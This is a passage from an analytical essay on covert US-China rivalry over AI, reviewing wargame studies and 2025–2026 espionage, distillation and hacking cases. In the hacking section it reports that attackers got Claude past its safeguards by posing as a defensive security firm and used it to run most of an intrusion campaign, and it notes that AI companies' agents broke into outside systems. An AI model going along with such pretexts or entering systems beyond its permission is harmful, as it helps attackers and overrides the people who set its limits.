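Doubt about who is responsible for an attack also slows people down. In an exercise reported in The Republic of Agora (2025), with separate scenarios involving China and Russia, players put off retaliating because they weren't sure who had attacked them. One said, "We want to impose costs but not escalate." Another described having to "hurry up and wait", taking forceful action while stalling for time until investigators could identify the attacker. Because the players' restraint came partly from not knowing who the attacker was, it might have ended once they found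 out.

### A secret way into the enemy's nuclear command

The most informative game is about nuclear weapons. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran it with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of Our State, which has nuclear weapons and an equally strong neighbour called Other State. In the first crisis, Other State stirs up a revolt in a disputed region and claims the region. In the second, it invades and mobilises its nuclear forces. The teams wrote a plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 listed actions and explaining their aims.

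At random, the researchers told some teams that they had an "exploit", a secret hacking method that could cut off Other State's ability to launch nuclear weapons, and some that they had a "vulnerability", meaning that Other State could do the same to them. Some teams had both and some had neither. The briefings described the two in nearly identical words. Either attack had a high chance of success and was relatively covert, but nobody knew how long its effect would last.

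| What the team had | Nuclear alert, first crisis | Used the exploit, first crisis | Used the exploit, second crisis | Used nuclear weapons, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | About half as many | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | Had none | 0% |

In the first crisis, most teams relied on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive preparations, and none used nuclear weapons. In the second, 85 per cent of teams launched air attacks and 81 per cent put their nuclear forces on alert, but only 9 per cent used nuclear weapons.

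Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, about 60 per cent in the first crisis and 48 per cent in the second said it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their weapons would work at all. Many strategists had expected the opposite, that a state that feared losing control of its weapons would fire them early.

The danger came from the exploit, since every team that used nuclear weapons had it. If the four groups were about equal in size, roughly nine teams used nuclear weapons. If the exploit had made no difference, there would be about a one in 500 chance that all nine had it. The difference between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because it amounts to about three teams.

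Players were more confident in the exploit than the briefing justified. In the second crisis, just over 30 per cent of the teams without one still planned a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command. Many players thought a cyberattack was less escalatory than other options because it was covert, but they often combined it with open force. Of the 43 teams that described plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces in that crisis, 20 relied on the cyberattack, 19 combined it with other kinds of attack, such as airstrikes, and only four planned to attack without it.

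The game's results give some reason to doubt that hardening AI projects would push rivals from covert sabotage to missile strikes. Covert access made open attack more attractive, and teams that didn't expect to have it seldom planned one against Other State's nuclear forces. The researchers conclude that more resilient networks would make attackers less confident and so more cautious. Better security at AI companies might have the same effect. But waiting was less dangerous in the game, because a team that left Other State's missiles alone still had its own missiles for deterrence. A government that left a rival's superintelligence project alone might expect to lose that protection too.

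Many vulnerable teams created a different danger by giving launch authority to lower-ranking commanders or automated systems so they could still retaliate. One team told its commanders to launch if Other State hacked its nuclear command, even if no nuclear weapon had landed. In AI 2027, OpenBrain takes a similar risk when it relies on an AI it can't fully trust for protection against Chinese hackers.

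### Games about an AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which players act for the United States and China or for AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Its facilitators described 43 games in a 2024 account. Giving companies their own players adds realism, because a firm that finds an intruder has its own reasons to keep quiet, and its government may be the last to find out. But the games went in different directions, and an observers' account of them can't isolate causes as well as an experiment in which researchers change one thing at a time.

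The exercises in the RAND Corporation's *Infinite Potential* series are set on the "day after" a crisis involving AGI. Players take the parts of the National Security Council's principal members and consider options that staff present to them (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*). In the Two Moonshots scenario, players who saw a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

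That result supports the claim that rivals escalate when they think the winner will keep its lead. All the players faced the same scenario, so the difference probably came from their beliefs. But nobody assigned those beliefs at random. People who already favour a tough policy towards China may also be quicker to conclude that being first will be decisive, and they may use that belief to justify their response as much as they act on it.

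The series also includes a scenario called Cyber Surprise, which sounds closest to covert rivalry. Rich Girven, writing about the purpose of the series, listed it among the reports still to come. RAND Europe has used the same method with officials who might have to manage a real crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. The culprits were criminals, so the officials didn't have to decide how to respond to a rival power.

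The AI Futures Project also runs games, and AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. A player in two of the project's games described very different results. In one, the American government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent, and it led an international pause that let humanity win easily. In the other, the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it was unwilling to accept either human extinction or American dominance. The AIs won easily, and the player thought China had much less leverage than the United States.

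Players in other AI games have attacked both covertly, as in Abecassis's exercises, and openly. In one game, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power. These accounts can't show how often players choose either kind of attack, but they show that players will consider attacks on AI projects that no government has yet carried out openly.

### Whether AI makes players bolder

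How serious a crisis is, and whether a team thinks it has an advantage that may not last, seem to matter more than whether the subject is AI. Teams in Schneider and colleagues' game became much more aggressive in a cyber crisis with no AI in the story. Among teams with only the exploit, its use rose from 45 per cent in the first crisis to 82 per cent in the second. AI games have also produced agreements to pause.

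AI rivalry tends to combine those two conditions. A team that believes in a first-mover advantage thinks the stakes are very high, and a team with spies inside a rival's project has an opportunity it could lose at any time. Players who are told both things have good reason to attack, but their decision is weak evidence of whether real leaders would believe either.

Most AI games also remove the uncertainty about whom to blame that made players in the 2025 exercise hesitate. In a game with one American team and one Chinese team, a team that discovers sabotage will probably blame the other at once. A fairer test would include a third country with a motive, a criminal group, and some failures that were nobody's fault.

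### How the format shapes the result

Short games are poor evidence on whether covert rivalry can last. Schneider and colleagues fit two crises into about three hours. One player said that an AI Futures exercise took more than six hours and another AI game took an hour and a half. Real investigators may need weeks or months to trace an attack, so a short game has to reveal the attacker quickly or end before anyone finds out. Players who have only an afternoon may also prefer dramatic moves to years of quiet monitoring.

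Some games have no opponent who can respond. In Schneider and colleagues' game, each team wrote its plans alone, and nothing it did in the first crisis changed the second. This let the researchers compare teams fairly, but the game measures willingness to attack, not what happens afterwards. The AI games have opponents, but someone has to decide what each move achieves, and the player who compared the two AI games complained that umpires had to make quick, improvised rulings.

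Those rulings matter a great deal for sabotage, because nobody knows how many months of progress a real operation would destroy. Covert rivalry will look tolerable if the organisers decide that a hacked training run sets the victim back two weeks, but the victim may retaliate openly if they decide on a year. The failure of sabotage to halt AI development in Abecassis's games reflects the umpires' assumptions as well as the players' choices. Schneider and colleagues deliberately gave teams an unrealistically powerful exploit to see whether even that would change decisions. It did, but the percentages describe a worst case.

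Assigned roles raise a similar problem, because an American playing a Chinese leader acts on an American's idea of China. The patient "Beijing" in the 2018 game may have been accurate, or it may have reflected what the players had read about Chinese strategy. AI 2027 drew on the tabletop exercises for its story, so it can't count as independent support for their findings.

It's hard to know whether the lack of real consequences makes players more reckless or more cautious. They might order an airstrike more readily because nobody will die, but they may also refuse to use nuclear weapons partly to look responsible in front of colleagues. One player in Schneider and colleagues' game reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team for wanting to use them. The economist Thomas Schelling recalled players coming to see such games as "either real or as one that could be real", so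 the pretence may fade after a while. Comparisons between groups in the same game are more reliable than the raw rates, because every group plays under the same unreal conditions.

Results can also depend on the method. Researchers gave similar nuclear scenarios to survey respondents and wargame players, and found that specialised nuclear weapons made escalation more likely in the survey but had a smaller effect in the game. Surveys about AI sabotage might therefore exaggerate how aggressively a group of leaders would act after hours of argument, though no one has compared the two methods for AI.

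### What leaders would know

Most games start with a briefing that explains what has happened, but experts who met in Washington in July 2025 gave reasons to doubt that real leaders would have one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports on their discussion, which included about 50 people from universities, industry and government. The Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, helped organise and fund it.

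The participants said that many leading AI companies protected their models about as well as a university or a start-up would. These companies can take a long time to notice a break-in and may learn of it from someone else. The participants were discussing the theft of model weights, but slow detection would also help a saboteur. They also thought the government had too few people who could explain to officials what a new AI system can do or how it might fail. They worried that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body best placed to help, lacked the staff and money for the job.

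The experts judged that attackers were adopting AI only gradually, because phishing and stolen passwords still worked. Their description of AI agents has become outdated faster than their other findings. They described systems that completed hour-long software tasks about half the time. In May 2026, METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, could complete tasks of 16 hours or more at that rate. But the experts already thought in 2025 that an agent able to work alone for a short time could make attacks faster and harder to control or trace.

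The Federation's policy options include having governments write plans for AI-related cyber crises and add attacks by autonomous agents to their exercises. A realistic exercise would begin without naming the attacker. Players might have only a company's report that its newest model is weaker than expected, an engineer who suspects sabotage, and a rival whose own project is doing well.

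## Covert operations around AI between the United States and China, 2025–2026

Anyone following covert operations between the United States and China has to rely on court papers, company reports and accusations by the two governments, whereas players in a wargame usually learn from the umpire who attacked them. Even if these sources are all accurate, they can leave out a lot. They describe extensive Chinese espionage, some of it aimed at AI, and intrusions into American infrastructure that could later be used for sabotage. China accuses the United States of similar operations. As of late November 2026, no confirmed case of a state sabotaging a frontier AI project appears to have become public.

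A criminal verdict is the strongest evidence available, because defence lawyers have had the chance to challenge the case behind it. An intelligence agency or a company may have good grounds for an accusation, but outsiders rarely see enough of the evidence to check it. Denials are the weakest evidence, since a guilty government would also deny involvement.

| Case | Kind of act | Public status |
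|---|---|---|
| Theft of Google's AI secrets | Espionage | Proven in an American court, though not that Beijing ordered it |
| Chinese companies copying American models | Mass querying | Alleged by three US agencies |
| Hacking campaign run with Claude | Espionage | Alleged by Anthropic |
| Nanjing company's operation, 2018–2026 | Espionage | Alleged in a sworn FBI statement; China denies such charges |
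| Access to American power, water and transport networks | Possible preparation for sabotage | Alleged by US officials; China denies it in public |
| Access to China's national time service | Possible preparation for sabotage | Alleged by China's security ministry; not confirmed by Washington |
| Drone strikes on data centres in the Gulf | Open attack in wartime | Reported by the owner, Amazon |

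### Thefts and suspected spies

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While secretly involved with technology companies in China, he had copied confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI models. Economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government, so the verdict doesn't show that Chinese intelligence recruited him or told him what to take. The files would help a rival build its own models, but they didn't include a finished model it could run.

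Other cases are still only accusations. *Trump Admin, US Businesses 'Need To Be Wary' Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026), an Epoch Times article, reports that in October 2026 prosecutors accused a Saudi software engineer at OpenAI of hiding a recording device in an office where the company discussed product plans and government work. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, cited the case as a reason to win the AI race. The engineer's nationality is also a reason not to assume that every suspected spy in an American laboratory works for China.

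The allegation with the most political effect concerned Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI. The New York Times reported that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a businesswoman whom American security services suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang resigned in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised, and that China's foreign ministry called the spying accusations "groundless". The publicly known suspicion concerns one person, and there is no known loss of secrets.

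### Copying models by questioning them

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers to a large number of questions. Companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In September 2026 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accused Chinese AI companies of distilling leading American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). The agencies accused six companies, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu (2026, *中美建立AI对话机制背景*).

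Anthropic had made a similar complaint in February. It said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which helps explain why such copying is hard to spot.

Distillation is hard to classify as a form of covert rivalry. Using false accounts to extract a competitor's methods is close to espionage, but it does not damage the copied model or take its weights. The agencies also accuse "China-based AI companies", whereas in Townsend's headline the accused is China. No public evidence establishes that the Chinese government directed the companies.

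It is also unclear how much the copying helps. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a scale based on users' preferences. With that lead, the American model would win about 55 per cent of direct comparisons. Distillation might partly explain why the gap is small, but so might good Chinese research. The comparison also predates the strongest models that American companies released later in the year.

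American companies have strong commercial reasons to stop the practice, and the agencies are encouraging them to. If they succeed, sabotage could become more tempting to Beijing, as it could if model weights were better protected.

### Hacking with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it considers Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude in a hacking campaign against about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The hackers got past Claude's safeguards by posing as a security firm doing defensive work. Claude then carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the operation, sending thousands of requests at a speed no human team could match. Only some of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude limited the damage by fabricating information, according to State of AI's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*.

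Anthropic was well placed to see how the hackers worked because they used its product. Its identification of the sponsor is harder to check. The disclosure led to letters from members of Congress and briefings by agencies, but no emergency session of the UN Security Council or NATO.

In this campaign, AI was mainly a tool for the intrusions rather than their target. The method still matters to the rivalry over AI because it reduces the work needed to break into any organization, including an AI laboratory. According to International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026), Google has since reported that some hackers are building automated systems that can do large parts of an intrusion with less human help, and that Chinese hackers put AI on the networks they breach, which helps them stay hidden.

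Companies may soon see less of this hacking. Kang Li of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, argues that Chinese hackers increasingly run Chinese models on their own computers, where American developers can't monitor them. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports his view in *Китайские хакеры, связанные с властями КНР, выдавали себя за бывшую сотрудницу*, which also covers a campaign against American specialists in AI policy. If he is right, a drop in disclosures like Anthropic's would be poor evidence that the hacking had declined.

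In that campaign, hackers emailed about ten experts on AI regulation, export controls and national AI strategy, offering to work with them. In some of the emails, they posed as Lynne Parker, a former senior White House science official. The invitations led to websites designed to steal passwords. The security company Proofpoint linked the group to China by its malware, network infrastructure and choice of targets, and concluded that the group wanted to learn about American policy as well as steal technology. In a crisis, this kind of spying might even reassure Beijing if it showed that Washington was not planning what Beijing feared.

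### The operation disrupted in August 2026

In late August 2026, American authorities blocked three internet domains belonging to the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company. An FBI agent wrote in an affidavit that hackers had operated through the company from 2018 to 2026, and the authorities say its customers included China's Ministry of State Security and its armed forces. The Indian Express lists NASA, the Senate, the Federal Reserve and the Departments of Justice and Energy among the networks the hackers targeted or breached. Because this wording also covers failed attempts, the hackers are not known to have entered every network on the list.

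According to court records reported in *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026), the operation ran through compromised internet-connected devices. This allowed the hackers to hide their activity among ordinary household traffic. Lumen Technologies, which runs part of the internet's backbone, described the same method from its own observations. Its account independently supports the description of how the network functioned, but provides less evidence about who paid for it.

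A 2024 leak from a different Chinese contractor makes the American account more believable. The leaked files, which did not come from an American investigation, showed that the contractor's clients included police, intelligence and military bodies. China has consistently denied allegations of state hacking.

The public accusations about the Nanjing company don't mention a frontier AI project. The Energy Department's national laboratories have some of the most powerful supercomputers in the United States, so an intrusion there could be relevant to AI, but nobody has said publicly that it was. Blocking three domains was a limited response to eight years of hacking, since the company can probably register others.

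### Access that could serve for sabotage

In 2023 American officials accused China of hacking the networks of military transport, water plants and power companies so that it could sabotage an American response to an invasion of Taiwan. They argued that the hackers had no legitimate reason to be there. A water plant holds few secrets worth years of access, so their inference about China's intentions is stronger than it would be if the target were a ministry or a laboratory. But it is still an inference, because the hackers did not switch anything off.

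China publicly denies the accusation, but its officials may have come closer to admitting it in private. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present reportedly took this as a tacit admission and a warning. If the report is right, it gives MAIM's supporters an example they need of a government using covert access to send a message while publicly denying responsibility. However, the message was vague and concerned Taiwan rather than AI.

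No one has shown that any of this access was built for attacks on AI. But a frontier data centre needs a large, steady supply of power, and an intruder inside a power company might be able to interrupt it, much as hackers do in CFG's Arms race scenario. Access that a military service obtained for a war over Taiwan might therefore become useful in a dispute over AI, with no new intrusion for defenders to detect.

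### China's accusations against the United States

In October 2025, China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long intrusion into the National Time Service Centre, which produces the country's standard time. The ministry said the agency began in 2022 by exploiting a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service, then used stolen passwords to enter the centre's network. It said the agency deployed 42 kinds of cyberweapon and tried to reach a precise ground-based timing system so that it could disable the system later. Banks, power grids and telecommunications depend on accurate time. In April 2025, police in Harbin had named three alleged NSA agents and accused them of attacks during the Asian Winter Games.

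China's accusation about the time service closely resembles the American one about water and power. In each case, a government says that its rival gained access to a civilian system in order to break it later, and offers some technical detail but no proof of intent. Outsiders have checked the American accusations more, because private companies in several countries track Chinese hackers and publish their findings. Chinese accusations come mostly from the state and companies close to it.

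That calls for caution about the details, but it is only a weak reason to doubt that the United States does such things. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked showed that the NSA had entered the networks of the Chinese company Huawei, and American hackers' part in Stuxnet is widely accepted. Washington has little incentive to describe its own operations, and Western companies have less to gain from exposing them than from exposing Chinese ones. The public record probably understates American activity more than Chinese activity.

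### Data centres as targets of influence and of drones

In June 2026 OpenAI published an account of Chinese-linked influence operations about data centres. *China's Three-Front War on American AI* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative blog, treats efforts to stir up American worries about data centres as one front in a wider attack that also includes the theft of trade secrets. The headline calls one of these fronts sabotage. That stretches the word, since persuading people to oppose a building does not damage it. A successful campaign could still delay construction by months, as covert sabotage might.

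Americans also have their own reasons to object to large data centres, including noise and electricity bills. OpenAI wants to build many of them and benefits if the public sees the opposition as foreign. Its account can be accurate about who was behind the posts without showing whether they changed anyone's mind.

Physical attacks on data centres have now happened in open war. In early March 2026, as Iran responded to American and Israeli strikes by attacking targets in the Gulf, Amazon said that drones directly hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon used these sites to provide ordinary cloud computing to customers in the region, and nothing suggests that anyone was training a frontier model there.

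The attacks show that a state will strike a commercial data centre. They are much weaker evidence of whether a state would do so to stop an AI project, because Iran was already at war. War also comes before the strikes on data centres in CFG's Hot war ending, but not on MAIM's escalation ladder.

### Why silence about sabotage is weak evidence

Washington and Beijing's accusations against each other concern theft, access and influence. None of the cases above involves a state damaging a frontier AI project or copying the weights of a leading American model. AI 2027 forecasts a theft of such weights in February 2027.

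Successful covert sabotage looks like an accident, so a lack of news reports is weak evidence that none has happened. News of fast16, for example, took a long time to come out. A company that finds an intruder may not want to tell its investors, and its government may want to keep the matter quiet while it investigates.

The absence of public reports of sabotage is weak evidence against a single successful attack and stronger evidence against a large campaign. To use invented numbers, an analyst might start with a 30 per cent probability that a state sabotaged a frontier project in 2025 or 2026, and a 10 per cent chance that any such operation would have become public by now. Hearing of none should lower the 30 per cent only to about 28. If the analyst instead suspected a campaign of ten separate operations, each with the same chance of becoming public, it should fall to about 13 per cent.

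Crude sabotage is harder to hide. If a state had burned down a leading company's data centre or cut its power for weeks, journalists would probably have reported the damage, even if they did not name the culprit.

### The incident channel

The United States and China discussed an emergency line for AI for about three years before announcing one. They held their first high-level talks on AI's dangers near San Francisco in 2023, and a large American delegation went to Switzerland for further talks in 2024. The Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when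 Anthropic's Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, alarmed both governments.

In September, CNN reported that American special forces had nearly boarded a Chinese cargo ship that spring because an AI-generated analysis wrongly indicated that it was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst rejected the intelligence. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter. Officials had been exploring an emergency channel since at least May, so CNN's story can at most have sped up that effort. Huxiu nonetheless treats the incident as the channel's direct cause, because senior officials met in New York two days after the story.

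On 25 and 26 September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the U.S. and Chinese governments published similar statements. Both said they would set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. In the texts quoted by ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the Americans promised the next exchange "by" November and called the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese promised it "in" November and called it AI.

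Huxiu described the planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents as still a concept at the time, with no agreement on who would judge whether an incident was serious enough to report. Beijing did not want Washington to set the definition alone. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for notifying each other. He said one likely trigger was an AI agent entering computers in the other country without permission (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*).

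In 2026, AI companies' own agents broke into outside systems, including the AI platform Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal. The victim of another such intrusion might mistake it for a rival's attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports the researcher Christopher LaRoche's point that neither government has an obvious way to assure the other that such an incident was an accident.

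The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. In China's account of the talks, in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Officials scheduled the next AI dialogue for 27 November (UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*), but whether it took place is unconfirmed. Up to then, neither government had announced that the channel was working, who would answer it or what they would have to report.

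A working hotline would help most with accidents, such as runaway software. It might do little about covert sabotage, because a government that had ordered an attack would not call to say so. The victim could ask, and an honest denial might stop it from retaliating against the wrong country. But a false denial would be easy, and if it were exposed, nobody would believe the next denial.

### Whether the rivalry meets the test for a lasting state

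The first condition for a lasting state is that hostile acts don't become more intense. Kang Li says that Chinese cyberattacks are becoming more frequent and harder to detect, which fits the reports of automated hacking. He thinks they go unpunished because they are limited to espionage and don't disable infrastructure. The attacks are therefore becoming more frequent and perhaps larger in scale, with no visible rise in destructiveness. The incident data up to 2020 showed much the same pattern. Even the rise in frequency could partly reflect better detection or more willingness to accuse.

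Whether this fails the condition depends on how much weight frequency deserves. Ten thefts harm a victim of espionage more than one does, but the harm is of the same kind. Destructive acts matter more for the risk of war, and their number seems not to have changed. But an intruder who has spent years inside a power company's network can start causing damage within an afternoon, so the capacity for destruction can grow without any increase in damage.

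The second condition, that both governments prefer to stay below open conflict, still seems to hold. American officials responded to the Nanjing operation with a court filing and blocked domains, and to the wider technological competition with publicly announced restrictions. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules on Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi told Trump that disagreements should be "managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating" (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

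The third condition is that the relationship withstands shocks, as diplomacy has done repeatedly. Chinese officials attended the talks in New York on 20 September and the summit that followed, despite the distillation accusations of 8 September. Neither the Nvidia affair nor the new chip rules prevented the November summit, the third between Trump and Xi in 2026. Bessent said the spying allegations did not come up at the summit, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On 23 and 24 November, officials met in Beijing to discuss farm trade, as Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola* reports.

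But the condition also requires hostile acts to fall back after a shock, and there is no evidence that they did. The summits and the spying have continued side by side. A sudden leap in capability is another kind of shock, and there the evidence is more encouraging. The publicly known response to Mythos was to reopen talks, though what happened in secret is unknown.

The trade truce supporting this calm also runs only until 10 January 2027. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* doubt how much Trump can deliver after his party lost both chambers of Congress in November, and some think Beijing sees him as a check on harder-line officials in Washington. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", but his own term ends in about two years.
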